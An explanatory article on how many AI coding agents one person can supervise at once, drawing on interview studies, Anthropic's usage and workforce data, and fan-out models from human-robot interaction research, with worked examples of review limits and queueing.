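# Supervising Many AI Agents at Once: How Far One Person's Attention Stretches

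## What does a person do when supervising many agents?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one, using tools to run code, call other programs and send messages. One agent's run on one task is a session, with its own history and requests for attention. The supervisor is the person who sets the tasks, answers the agents and accepts or rejects their work. A background agent works while its supervisor does something else, and reports back when it is finished or stuck. A fleet is all the agents that one supervisor has running at the same time. Most knowledge about fleets comes from programming. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of customer traffic by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. By Anthropic's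 later count, users of Claude Code, its programming agent, now average 20 hours a week with it.

Supervising many agents became practical once agents could work for many minutes without a reply. Anthropic measured the length of turns in Claude Code, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks something or the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to do anything else. Three sessions at that pace would produce a stop roughly every 15 seconds. The growth was in the longest turns. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, before falling somewhat. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) includes one programmer's anecdotal claim, posted on Reddit in the summer of 2026, that agents with a good plan ran "for days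 without interruption".

Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 developers from their own research organisation who regularly ran several sessions, and found that idle time while a single agent worked consistently led them to start another. One developer thought the old joke about programmers lounging around while their code compiles no longer applied. With five or six sessions going, this developer was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine".

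### One supervisor, three sessions

Long and colleagues describe the work through an invented developer, Amelia, who has five tickets (written requests for one change each) in two projects. On a support website, she must fix a list's paging, add a data export and improve the screen shown when the list is empty. In a separate program for importing data, she must make failed operations retry and then write tests for the retries. The paging fix and the export change the same file, so two agents working at once could make conflicting edits. The tests depend on how the retries behave, so they must wait until that work is done. Amelia therefore starts three agent sessions and holds two tickets back, and a fourth session would not have saved her a round of work.

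Each agent first needs a task description it can act on. One of the 19 developers Park and colleagues observed includes the situation, success criteria and cautions in every plan. Developers in the *ParallelPilot* interviews also listed the relevant files and attached notes on earlier work.

Then Amelia starts the agents and waits. About a minute later the retry agent stops to ask whether the program should abandon the whole import or skip the one record when every retry has failed. The agent needs her to decide how the product should behave, and it makes no progress until she replies. She answers in that session's window, and later the same agent asks a follow-up question about error codes. Such questions are ordinary. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for stopping in a sample of 500,000 completed turns, and the most common was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35 per cent).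 Missing passwords or access made up 12 per cent, and requests for approval 11 per cent.

Amelia can tell fairly easily when an agent is waiting for her, because the researchers' dashboard turns its session yellow and makes it blink. The real developers watched for a spinning icon to stop, and occasionally found an agent whose question no one had answered. A stall is even harder to notice because there is no signal. In one example from the interviews, a deployment (the release of new software to the machines that run it) should have taken two or three minutes but was still going after ten. To notice that, a supervisor has to remember how long the job should take.

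Meanwhile, the agent on the empty-list screen reports that it has finished. Amelia reads its changes and accepts them. The export starts, in the same window as the paging repair, only after she has checked that repair too. A finished ticket can therefore hold up the next one while it waits for her to accept it. If she had disliked a result, she could have fixed it herself or sent it back with a correction, which would have set the agent running again. One developer in Park and colleagues' study described checking for "the gap between my intent and the result." This gap arises because a written plan leaves things out and the agent guesses at them.

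A supervisor therefore has to plan, monitor, answer, review and remember. Remembering is the easiest to overlook. One developer told Long and colleagues that after concentrating on one window, they could not recall, or even find, the instructions they had given in another. A supervisor can also attend closely to only one session at a time. While Amelia reads the finished screen, nobody is watching the other two agents, and the interviewed developers often missed updates after turning away even briefly.

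### Supervisory control and span of control

Engineers called this kind of work "supervisory control" decades before language models. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) defines it as everything a person does when acting through a computer on a complex, partly automatic process, such as an aircraft, a power plant or a robot. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed an early example, in which people direct remote underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. The name is based on an analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back a summary of the results.

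Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's work into five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening where necessary, and learning from the experience. The steps feed back into one another at different speeds. The supervisor makes small adjustments while monitoring almost at once, gives new instructions some time after intervening, and applies the lessons of one job to planning another much later.

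Amelia's work fits that cycle with a few changes, which Park and colleagues identified by watching developers work on their own tasks for about 40 minutes and then asking them to draw what they did. Planning and instructing had merged, because a plan in plain language already serves as the instruction. Waiting had become a separate stage, in which the developer stops looking and plans another task or watches YouTube. Review had separated from monitoring, because a coding agent, unlike an autopilot holding its course, produces text that someone has to judge. The researchers had shown participants Sheridan's five steps before they drew, which may partly explain the resemblance, so the differences are more informative. Reddit discussions also suggest that review is distinct from monitoring. Of the 1,114 passages about supervision that the researchers marked in 30 threads, 366 concerned review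 and 73 monitoring, though these counts reflect what people write about, not how they spend their time.

Sheridan and Hennessy already expected one person to supervise many machines, but said that the supervisor cannot be aware of everything that happens at once. They conjectured that wider control and longer delays make loss of control more likely, unless the machines can interpret broad commands sensibly. Coding agents can do that to a considerable degree, which is why fleets of them work at all. But they fill gaps in the commands by guessing, so their results need inspection. Robotics researchers later introduced a measure of how many machines one person can supervise, called fan-out, which is the largest number that person can keep usefully busy.

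Sheridan, in *Automation*, compared modelling a person's relation to automation with modelling management, and doubted that any single model could cover it. In management, the number of subordinates, human or machine, that one supervisor directs is called the span of control. A reference entry titled *Span of Control* traces the idea to Sir Ian Hamilton, who concluded in 1922 from studies of British military leaders that they could effectively control no more than three to six people directly. The underlying assumption was that a manager has limited time, energy and attention. More than a decade later, V. A. Graicunas argued that the interactions between a manager and subordinates multiply geometrically as the group grows. Amelia faces a small version of this when she looks for tickets that might conflict, because three tickets make three pairs to check and five make ten.

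Modern managers often exceed Hamilton's range. In *Span of Control*, an analysis for the polling company Gallup, Harter gives an American average of 12.1 direct reports in 2025. A minority of very large teams pulls that average up, and the median is about five to six. These numbers don't carry over to agents, because the workable span depends on how often each subordinate needs attention and for how long, and agents differ greatly from employees on both counts. Harter recommends one meaningful conversation a week with each employee and considers 15 to 30 minutes enough, whereas Amelia's retry agent needed her attention after one minute and again soon afterwards.

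### Approving, watching and checking afterwards

A supervisor can check an agent's work before each action, during the run or at the end, and these options require very different amounts of attention.

By default, a person using Claude Code approves each action at a prompt before the agent takes it. This can stop a harmful command before it runs, but the supervisor has to stay close, and every unanswered prompt leaves an agent idle. Approving each action also becomes less practical as tasks get longer. In Anthropic's sample of customer traffic, 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, against 67 per cent on highly complex ones. A long run of prompts can also cause approval fatigue, the tendency to allow requests without examining them.

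A person who watches and intervenes lets the agent act freely, reads along and stops it when something looks wrong. Experienced users move toward this approach. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that the share passed 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5 per cent of turns among new users to around 9 per cent among experienced ones. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring. That is plausible, but someone who no longer approves each step has more occasion to interrupt, and the figures don't measure whether anyone was watching during the roughly 91 per cent of turns without an interruption. Watching is also harder with many agents, because a person can follow one agent's work closely or glance at several.

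Checking finished work is the only one of these methods that lets the supervisor leave while the agent works. The supervisor returns to a completed change, reads it, runs the tests, tries the feature and decides whether to accept it. By then, a wrong assumption made in the first minute may have shaped everything built on it, and the agent may have done something that cannot be undone, such as emailing a customer. The supervisor can still discard bad code that has not been released. Anthropic classed only 0.8 per cent of the tool calls it sampled as irreversible, which helps explain why programmers can rely so much on checking afterwards.

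### When there is more to review than time allows

A fleet of agents can finish more work than its supervisor can review carefully. If the supervisor still reviews everything carefully, results may pile up and agents sit idle, so adding another agent doesn't increase the amount of work accepted. Alternatively, the supervisor may spend less time on each result and accept more of them, which increases output but makes review shallower.

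Programmers recognised early that review limits how many agents they can run in parallel. *New trend*, a newsletter report on the practice, quotes Simon Willison, a software engineer who had been sceptical of parallel agents because the "natural bottleneck" was how fast he could review the results. Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, told the report's author, Gergely, that he had cut back on parallel agents: "it's only so much my mind can review!"

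Shallower review is not necessarily careless. Park and colleagues describe a growing debate among practitioners over whether a person must review every change an agent makes. Some argue that people should review only the risky or consequential changes. Automated tests may catch some of what a quick reading misses. However, completing more work does not necessarily make people feel more in control of it. When Long and colleagues gave 16 developers their dashboard, the developers completed more tickets but reported no significant gain in their sense of control.

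The two outcomes can occur together. A supervisor who has *T* minutes for review and spends *r* minutes on each result can accept at most *T*/*r* results, however many agents are running. With two hours a day and 20 minutes per result, the limit is six. But the supervisor can vary *r* from one result to the next. If two risky changes get 40 minutes each and routine ones get five, the remaining 40 minutes cover eight routine changes, and the day's total rises to ten. Review still limits the risky work, since at most three such changes would fit into the day, while more routine work gets through because nobody reads it closely.

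Willison's practice looks much like this. He came round to using parallel agents while still reviewing only one significant change at a time, and found a growing number of other tasks, such as research and maintenance, that he could start alongside without much extra mental load. The ceiling can also lead to skimming, because a supervisor with a full queue and idle agents may start to read faster. Determining which outcome has occurred therefore requires measuring the time spent on each result and the errors that got through, as well as the amount of work accepted.

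## How many agents do people run today, and what fills their time?

Developers who regularly run agents in parallel mostly run about three at once, based on interviews with 14 developers that Long and colleagues conducted at Microsoft Research before building their dashboard. Eight of the 14 said they usually ran three sessions, and most worked with two to four. The most each had run at once ranged from three to eight. One developer also described a cloud-based setup for distributing small, isolated issues across 20 sessions.

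The researchers invited people with extensive experience of running more than two sessions, and ten of the 14 participants had done so more than 30 times. Half were doctoral students on research internships. The interviews therefore indicate how experienced users tend to work, but not how many programmers run several sessions at once. Even these participants estimated that, on average, they did only 45.3 per cent of their coding with several sessions, compared with 48.6 per cent with a single session and 6.1 per cent without AI. Their estimates varied widely, and three put the parallel share at 80 per cent or more.

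The developers added sessions to fill idle time, and one described the aim as "trying to keep them and myself busy". Someone who adds agents until no idle time is left has no spare time when an agent gets into trouble or a result takes longer to read than expected. The developers missed questions and lost track of sessions, which is consistent with this. To cope, they spread terminal windows over several monitors, kept logs in text files and built their own dashboards. In the researchers' later experiment, a purpose-built dashboard raised the peak number of agents by about one on average.

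Agent sessions add some strain on a supervisor's attention even when they need nothing at the moment. The software engineer Addy Osmani writes in *Your parallel Agent limit* that running four agents means keeping four mental models at once, each with its own code, problem and estimate of "how wrong could this quietly be going?" He thinks people underestimate the last of these most. The supervisor has to keep it in mind even while the agent is working normally.

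### Anthropic's study of its own staff

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger record to examine how agents have changed work at the company. It combines employment records and logs of AI use with surveys, calendars, internal messages, hiring decisions and 17 interviews, according to a Spanish-language account in Diario TI, *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales*.

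In March 2026, agents at Anthropic first ran for more total hours than employees worked, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. That total includes both agents that employees direct in interactive sessions and agents that run autonomously. By August, the interactive agents alone ran for six hours for every hour employees worked. In the research departments, the ratio was 19 to one, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*.

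The six-to-one ratio compares agent hours with employee hours, so it doesn't show how many agents each person runs at once. Diario TI explains that the researchers assumed a 40-hour week for each employee. For the agents, they added up the running time of every agent and subagent (an agent that another agent starts), leaving out waits longer than 30 minutes. Six to one then means 240 agent hours a week for each employee. That averages six agents running at once if all the work happens within the 40 working hours, but fewer than one and a half if it is spread over all 168 hours of the week. A session that starts five subagents for an hour can add six agent hours to the total, even though the employee gives one instruction and reads one answer, so an employee could reach the ratio while supervising one session or a dozen.

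Interactive agents also spend most of their time waiting. Diario TI reports that agents were waiting for new instructions during about 80 per cent of the elapsed time in interactive sessions. Business Today and the Fortune article *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also give the figure as a share of session time. However, the summary attached to the Fortune article gives it as the share of session *delays* that result from waiting for a person, which would be a very different finding. If an agent worked for 50 minutes of an hour and its user caused eight of the ten minutes of delay, the user would account for 80 per cent of the delays but only 13 per cent of the elapsed time. Elapsed time is the better reading because all three accounts agree on it.

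It is harder to establish how much of the waiting happened while the employee was at work. If someone leaves a session open at six in the evening and returns to it at nine the next morning, that adds 15 hours of waiting. If the agent had worked for two hours during the day and waited for one, waiting would make up a third of the elapsed time without the night and 89 per cent with it. The 30-minute cut-off would remove nights, lunches and longer meetings, but Diario TI reports it as a rule for counting agent hours and doesn't say whether it also applies to the 80 per cent. Without knowing that, nobody can treat that figure as the share of the working day in which agents stand idle because people are too busy.

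The waiting share can also be high when the supervisor is not overloaded. If each turn took 45 seconds, the median for Claude Code, and a person with a single session needed three minutes to read the result and write the next instruction, the agent would wait for 80 per cent of the time. Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck for agent output, and they are right in the sense that an interactive agent stops until someone replies. But in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, a commentary on the study, the software engineer Hochstein (2026) points out that the researchers never discuss whether keeping agents busy is important to the business.

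The estimate of reading time is better evidence that attention is short. The researchers worked out how long employees would need to read everything their agents write in a week. They assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute and 0.75 words per token, the unit of text that a language model produces. Hochstein gives the results by department:

| Department | Hours to read one week's agent output | Share of a 40-hour week |
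|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

At 250 words a minute, a pace for ordinary prose, 424 hours of reading comes to more than six million words. Much of this text is presumably commentary on the agent's own steps, commands and drafts that it later replaced, which nobody needs to read. But careful reading of code is slower than 250 words a minute. The estimate shows that engineers at Anthropic cannot be reading everything and have to choose what to skip, but for these reasons it doesn't measure how many hours of review the work deserved.

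Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents produced 34 to 47 tokens a second, while an average adult reads about five. Even a single agent, if it generated text without pausing, would write six to nine times as fast as a person could read.

Anthropic employees have responded with what the study calls "meta-work", which includes building tools to see what agents are doing and monitoring chains of agents. Its share of interactive sessions rose from 10 per cent in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent in spring 2026. Infrastructure staff had the highest share, at 29 per cent. Hochstein's examples include writing specifications for runs with many agents, giving agents performance reviews, having one agent check another's output, and building an agent to sort the requests of all the others. The percentages cover only what sessions were about, so they exclude time employees spent reading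 or thinking outside a session.

The agent that sorts requests addresses the complaint that agents raise trivial and serious questions in the same way. An engineer compared them to small children, one of whom announces "I need my juice box opened and it's an emergency" with the same level of concern as another who is bleeding from a cut finger. The supervisor has to look at each request to tell how serious it is, so even a request that could have waited interrupts them.

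In an April 2026 staff survey, 20 per cent said their work had moved from doing tasks to "managing Claudes", according to Infobae's *Anthropic redujo a la mitad la contratación de empleados jóvenes* (2026). Coding-agent sessions among non-technical staff rose from two a month in August 2025 to 90 a month in May 2026, Financial Express reports.

The median employee also spent 20 per cent more time in meetings than a year earlier, and technical staff without management duties spent 16 per cent more. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes part of the increase to the company's growth and part to its hiring in non-technical roles. The researchers say people need to settle more questions of strategy face to face. While people are in meetings, their interactive agents may be waiting for an answer.

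Anthropic is an unusual company to generalise from. It makes the agents, and one employee spoke of an "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything. Its workforce also tripled in a year, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese report on the study. That growth would have changed how people spent their time even without agents. The study doesn't compare these changes with those at any other company.

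The researchers compared 192 engineers at the company who adopted coding agents with 74 who did not during the same period. The adopters' code output rose sharply after they adopted the agents. However, the engineers chose whether to adopt, and the researchers acknowledge that people with more ambitious projects had more reason to do so. The comparison also measures code output, so it can't separate the effect of agents on meetings or meta-work from the effect of growth.

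The evidence on whether review suffered is incomplete. The researchers found no difference between code written by people and code written by agents on several signs of later correction or deletion, though they accept that these signs miss some aspects of quality. The study shows what heavy use of agents can look like at a company with strong reasons to use them as much as possible, so its results may not be typical of other firms.

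### The parts that developers keep

Park and colleagues divide the work of supervision into seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching, fixing by hand and updating assets. Teaching means giving the agent further instructions, typically because a result fell short. Updating assets means recording guidance where later sessions can use it, such as in a file of standing instructions, so the developer doesn't have to repeat it. Counts of sessions and hours don't show which of these stages need a person.

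The researchers built the scheme from the first eight of their 19 developers, then checked it against each of the remaining 11. They removed one stage and added one loop along the way, and stopped recruiting when later sessions produced nothing new. All 19 had at least three years of professional or research experience.

The researchers applied the scheme to Reddit discussions and found three demands that run through several stages. Developers have to keep the agent doing what they intended, hold its work to a higher standard than completion, and keep track of what it has done well enough to understand it. They cope by putting more effort into planning, giving some of the supervision to other agents, and turning repeated guidance into reusable assets.

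Those strategies give a rough idea of what work stays with the person. Developers can hand some of the checking to another agent and put recurring corrections in a file. They put more of their own effort into planning, because a clear plan leaves the agent less to guess. Understanding is hard to hand over at all. A second agent may confirm that a change works, but the developer still needs to know how it works to write the next plan.

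The stages describe how a person supervises just one piece of work, because each developer worked on one task and only one of the 19 used two agents independently of each other. In a fleet, several such cycles overlap, so one agent may finish and need review while the supervisor is still planning another's task.

### Accounts of larger fleets

Individual programmers have reported running more agents than the developers at Microsoft Research usually did. When Simon Willison described his change of mind in October 2025, his limit was reviewing one significant change at a time. In January 2026, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said that he ran ten or more sessions at once. An engineer at Mergify, which makes tools for merging code, went from two sessions to a dozen. Jarred Sumner used about 50 workflows to port Bun, the program he created for running JavaScript, to a new foundation.

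These figures don't show a rise from one agent to 50, because people who have made a large fleet work are more likely to write about it than people who gave up. Some of those who write also have a commercial interest. Cherny works for Anthropic, which also bought Bun in December 2025.

The accounts also count different things. Willison's limit of one excludes the lighter tasks he ran alongside. Cherny's ten are sessions, and each can stop to ask him a question. A workflow is generally a scripted series of steps in which a program decides when to start each agent and where to send its output, so running 50 workflows doesn't necessarily mean holding 50 conversations.

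A port also suits a large fleet because the old version already defines what the new one should do. Automated tests can compare the two, so less depends on a person reading the code. Long and colleagues cite a similar claim from Cursor, which makes a code editor, that a single engineer with a fleet of agents shortened an 18-month migration. Amelia's retry agent had no such reference for whether a failed record should stop the whole import.

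### Agents running and agents supervised

To supervise an agent in any useful sense, a person has to answer its questions, follow it closely enough to notice trouble, and judge its result. An agent can run without any of this. A supervisor can also be fully occupied when hardly any agents are running. If agents spend 80 per cent of their time waiting for a person, then on average two of ten open sessions are running and the other eight need an answer or a review. A count of running agents would miss those eight.

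In the opposite case, a fleet runs for hours with almost no one attending to it. *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting* (Blahunka, 2026) times one night in which Claude Code agents built 11 features for Blahunka's note-taking app. One session acted as manager. For each feature, it started a new agent to build it, approved that agent's plan, had two others review the change, and merged the result once the builder had fixed the problems they found. The night involved 11 building agents and 22 reviews, but Blahunka had set up the agents to report to the manager instead of to him.

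Blahunka's agents were also idle for much of the night, but not because they were waiting for people. Building the features one after another took 14.6 hours, and the model was working for only 26 per cent of that time. He had another agent classify every second of the remaining time as test runs, builds, checks in a simulated phone, other commands or gaps between messages, with an expected error of about 10 per cent. After he made a few changes, the next run produced twice as many features. Such waits also occur in daytime sessions, and more human attention would not shorten them.

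Agents can also generate most of one another's work. *Most of our Claude spend went on agents talking to each other* (SoluTerminal, 2026) breaks down one week of the company's own use in November 2026. Turns started by messages from other agents accounted for 57 per cent of its spending on Claude, and turns started by people accounted for about 20 per cent. This is a vendor's account of its own agents, and one week at one company proves little about others, but it does show how far a fleet's activity can grow without a matching increase in people's requests.

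Businesses in general don't appear to run many agents around the clock. Ara Kharazian and Ryan Stevens, economists at the corporate card company Ramp, reasoned that autonomous agents would spread AI use more evenly over the week than other business activity. An even spread would put about 14 per cent of AI use on Sundays. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) reports that Sundays accounted for 9.8 per cent of the tokens used by Ramp's business customers in the last quarter of 2025, and 6.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. Card transactions had almost the same Sunday share, 6.5 per cent.

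The economists concluded that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours. The weekly pattern is good evidence that employees start it but much weaker evidence that they supervise it, because an agent that someone starts on a Tuesday morning uses tokens that day whether or not anyone looks at what it does.

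## How is the largest workable number of agents calculated?

The usual way to calculate the largest workable number of agents, called the fan-out, is to compare how long an agent can run alone with how much attention it needs afterwards. Olsen and Goodrich (2003) proposed this method for robots in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*.

### From one agent's cycle to a limit

Olsen and Goodrich started with how a robot performs while its user ignores it. Its effectiveness, such as how fast it approaches a target, tends to fall over time. Neglect tolerance is how well the robot stays effective without attention. Neglect time (NT) is how long it stays above a minimum effectiveness chosen by the user. Interaction time (IT) is how long the user must then spend on the robot before leaving it alone again. This includes working out which robot needs help, finding out what has happened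 to it, deciding what it should do next and giving the command. With a coding agent, it also includes reading the finished work.

An agent therefore goes through a repeating cycle that lasts IT + NT, and it needs its supervisor for IT of that. The share of the supervisor's time that it takes up is its attention demand:

attention demand = IT / (IT + NT)

The attention demands of all the agents can't add up to more than the whole of the supervisor's time. If the agents are identical, the largest possible number is therefore one divided by the attention demand:

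fan-out = (IT + NT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

NT/IT is the number of other agents the supervisor can deal with while one agent runs, and the added one is that agent itself.

If an agent runs for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention, its cycle lasts 25 minutes, its attention demand is 20 per cent, and its fan-out is five. The supervisor spends the first five minutes on agent A and then five minutes each on B, C, D and E. E's turn ends at minute 25, just as A finishes the run it began at minute 5. A sixth agent would make A wait until minute 30 without increasing output, because the supervisor would still get through one result every five minutes, or 12 an hour.

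A higher fan-out doesn't necessarily mean more work gets done. If the same agent took 40 minutes on the same task, its fan-out would rise to nine, but nine such agents would still deliver only 12 results an hour. Olsen and Goodrich similarly noted that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time but doesn't help when the aim is to reach a target quickly.

Longer runs do help if each one achieves more for the same attention, but they may also take longer to set up. Olsen and Goodrich imagined a robot that could work alone for long periods if its user first described the world and the desired behaviour in formal logic. Writing the description could take enough effort to cancel out the gain. Similarly, an agent that runs for an hour but needs 20 minutes of planning and review has a fan-out of four, lower than the 20-minute agent's.

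Researchers can also calculate fan-out by measuring attention demand directly. *Plan or not* (2014), a study of search-and-rescue robots, gave participants puzzles to solve while working with a robot, and measured how much of their time the robot took. The fan-out was 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that couldn't, which correspond to attention demands of about 43 and 60 per cent. These fan-outs round down to two robots and one robot respectively.

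### Activity time

Neglect time was hard to measure. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, first put a simulated robot at a random point in a maze, gave it a random goal and timed how long it kept going before it arrived or got stuck. In practice, people consistently left robots alone for less time than this.

Videotapes showed why. When users saw a robot heading into a dead end, they redirected it before it got stuck, and they set nearer goals because they didn't trust the robots to get around small obstacles. The researchers also had no good measure of how much a robot's activity overlapped with the user's attention to it.

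They therefore replaced neglect time with activity time (AT), which runs from a user's command until the robot stops making progress or the user gives it another command. Fan-out then becomes AT/IT, without the "+ 1", because activity time already includes any time the robot works while its user attends to it. If the robot is active for a proportion *O* of the interaction time, then AT = *O* × IT + NT. A car moves almost the whole time its driver is steering, so *O* is close to 1 and fan-out is about NT/IT + 1, as before. A factory robot stands still while someone sets it up, so *O* is 0 and fan-out is NT/IT.

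A coding agent that has finished its task is more like the factory robot, because it does nothing while its supervisor reads the result. In the 20-and-5-minute example, the activity-time version therefore gives four instead of five. The two answers are compatible because the supervisor has five agents in total, four of which are running at any moment while the supervisor attends to the fifth.

Olsen and Wood measured fan-out by giving each person 18 simulated robots, far more than anyone could use, and counting how many were active on average. This avoided the many long trials needed for the more obvious method, which is to keep adding robots until people's results stop improving. The robots had to find ten targets in a maze whose unexplored parts were hidden. The simplest robots stopped at the first obstacle, others bounced off and kept trying, and the most capable planned a route around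 nearby obstacles. All three types had the same controls. Some early participants had taken their payment without trying hard, so the researchers ran the main tests as races, with eight people competing for cash prizes.

| Robot | Fan-out with 35% obstacles | With 22% obstacles | With 35% obstacles and a smaller display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at obstacles | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.12 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.47 |
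| Plans around obstacles | 5.11 | 9.09 | 3.97 |

More capable robots and emptier mazes raised fan-out. The smaller display, which forced people to scroll, lowered it.

Olsen and Wood couldn't time people's thinking, so they estimated the effort of each interaction by dividing activity time by fan-out. If their equation was right, this estimate should depend on the controls and not on the type of robot. In the first race, the estimates for the three types were 3.06, 2.77 and 2.88, with no statistically significant difference. By the researchers' definitions, the estimate is roughly the average time between commands. People therefore gave commands at about the same rate whichever robots they had, while the better robots did more with each command. This is good evidence that people's attention was the limiting factor.

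The equation worked less well when the researchers varied the robots' speed. With the slowest bouncing robots, people kept 4.44 active and the estimated effort was 3.51. With the fastest, they kept 1.62 active and the estimated effort was 2.53. Olsen and Wood attribute the difference to the extra monitoring and switching needed when more robots are active. Interaction time therefore grows with the fleet, but it is fixed in the simple formula. If the example's five-minute interaction time grew by the same proportion, to about seven minutes, the limit would drop from five agents to just under four.

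### Fleets of different agents

A single ratio can't describe a fleet that mixes quick jobs with slow ones. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) call a mixed team feasible if the operator can neglect each robot long enough to deal with all the others. Each robot's neglect time must therefore be at least the sum of the other robots' interaction times.

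Suppose one agent runs unattended for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention, a second runs for 60 and needs 15, and a third runs for 6 before stopping with a question that needs 2. Their attention demands are 20, 20 and 25 per cent, so the supervisor is free for 35 per cent of the time. The fleet still isn't feasible, because the first two agents need 20 minutes of attention and the third can run for only 6. The second agent's 15-minute review alone is too long, so the supervisor must either interrupt it or leave the third agent idle. Leaving a coding agent idle usually only delays its work, but a neglected robot may drive into something.

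Crandall and colleagues also found a way to estimate neglect and interaction times without running large teams. They had 40 students guide a simulated robot through mazes, then leave it for a set period of 5 to 60 seconds to do arithmetic or guide another robot. The researchers tracked the robot's progress towards its goal to measure how quickly its performance fell while the student was away and how long the student took to restore it. After 30 seconds of neglect, robots that followed a list of waypoints were still working at about 40 per cent of capacity, while those that needed a joystick, or a new instruction at every junction, had fallen to around zero.

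These curves give a neglect time only after someone has decided how far performance may fall. A higher standard requires the supervisor to return sooner, so the same robot or agent can have different fan-outs under different standards. A supervisor might leave an agent alone for an hour on a throwaway prototype but for only ten minutes on code that handles payments.

Crandall and colleagues tested whether such measurements could predict how a team performs. They took them from 13 people and compared the predictions with the results of 24 others, who each managed three robots in a search. The predictions were close overall, particularly in simple mazes. In complex mazes, people whose robots needed frequent instructions finished faster than predicted. The model treated the robots' tasks as separate, but any robot could collect any goal, so these people stationed robots in different areas and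 ignored those with no goal nearby.

### Waiting for the supervisor

An agent may also have to wait because its supervisor is busy elsewhere or hasn't noticed that it has stopped. Cummings and colleagues extended the fan-out model to include waiting times, as Whetten, Goodrich and Guo note in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*. Adding the waiting time in each cycle (WT) to the interaction time gives:

fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

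With five minutes of waiting per cycle, the example's fan-out falls to 20/10 + 1, or three.

This version counts waiting time as the supervisor's interaction time. That is reasonable when the supervisor is looking for the agent that has stopped or working out what it was doing. It overcounts when an agent is waiting for the supervisor to finish with another, because the supervisor is using those minutes productively and the other agent's interaction time already includes them. Three is therefore a cautious figure. Queueing still reduces the work each agent does. An agent that waits for five minutes in every cycle runs for 20 minutes out of 30 instead of 20 out of 25.

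### What the supervisor believes

In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) address the problem of trust that Olsen and Wood saw on their videotapes. They split neglect time into how long a robot can run by itself and how long its operator thinks it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, and the operator falls further below that limit as the gap between ability and estimate grows. In the 2025 study, the two most common earlier models overestimated fan-out, and the new model was more accurate.

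In the 20-and-5-minute example, an estimate that is too low or too high can do damage. A supervisor who thinks the agent can be trusted for only ten minutes will return after ten, which reduces the fan-out from five to three. One who expects it to last 35 minutes will leave it idle for 15. If that happens with all five agents, an average of 2.5 will be running at any moment, compared with four if the supervisor returned on time.

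*A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) describes a simulation for comparing fan-out models. A player directs a team of robots to collect keys and open a series of locks before time runs out. While dealing with a robot, the player estimates how long it will work alone. After that, the player can't watch the robot continuously and sees only a projected path and a countdown based on that estimate. The program records how many robots are active each second. In the simpler version of the game, robots travel in straight lines at a set speed, so the program can also calculate how long each could actually have worked without help.

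The new model was also more accurate in *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025), which used a different test environment with more uncertainty. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, reports the same advantage across three experiments and concludes that making robots more autonomous isn't enough if operators' habits of attention don't match what the robots can do. Perkins also extended the model to people who command robots in groups. Commanding them this way allows larger teams, but the operator can see and direct each robot less well.

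### Do AI agents fit the assumptions?

The limit of five depends on every run lasting 20 minutes. Real runs vary, from under a minute to over 45 minutes in Anthropic's measurements of Claude Code. As a result, several agents sometimes stop together. At other times they are all running, and the supervisor has nothing to review and can't use the free time to get ahead on later reviews.

A standard queueing calculation shows the effect of random variation in these times. Suppose runs still average 20 minutes and interactions still average 5 minutes, but both now follow an exponential distribution, with many short ones and a few very long ones.

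| Agents | Results reviewed per hour, fixed times | Wait per result, fixed times | Results reviewed per hour, varying times | Wait per result, varying times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.2 | none | 6.6 | 2 min |
| 4 | 9.6 | none | 8.3 | 4 min |
| 5 | 12 | none | 9.6 | 6 min |
| 6 | 12 | 5 min | 10.6 | 9 min |
| 8 | 12 | 15 min | 11.6 | 16 min |

When times vary, five agents do only as much work as four did with fixed times, and there is no longer a clear point at which adding another agent stops helping. Eight agents come close to the maximum of 12 results an hour, but each result waits an average of 16 minutes. The largest workable number therefore depends partly on how much waiting the supervisor will accept.

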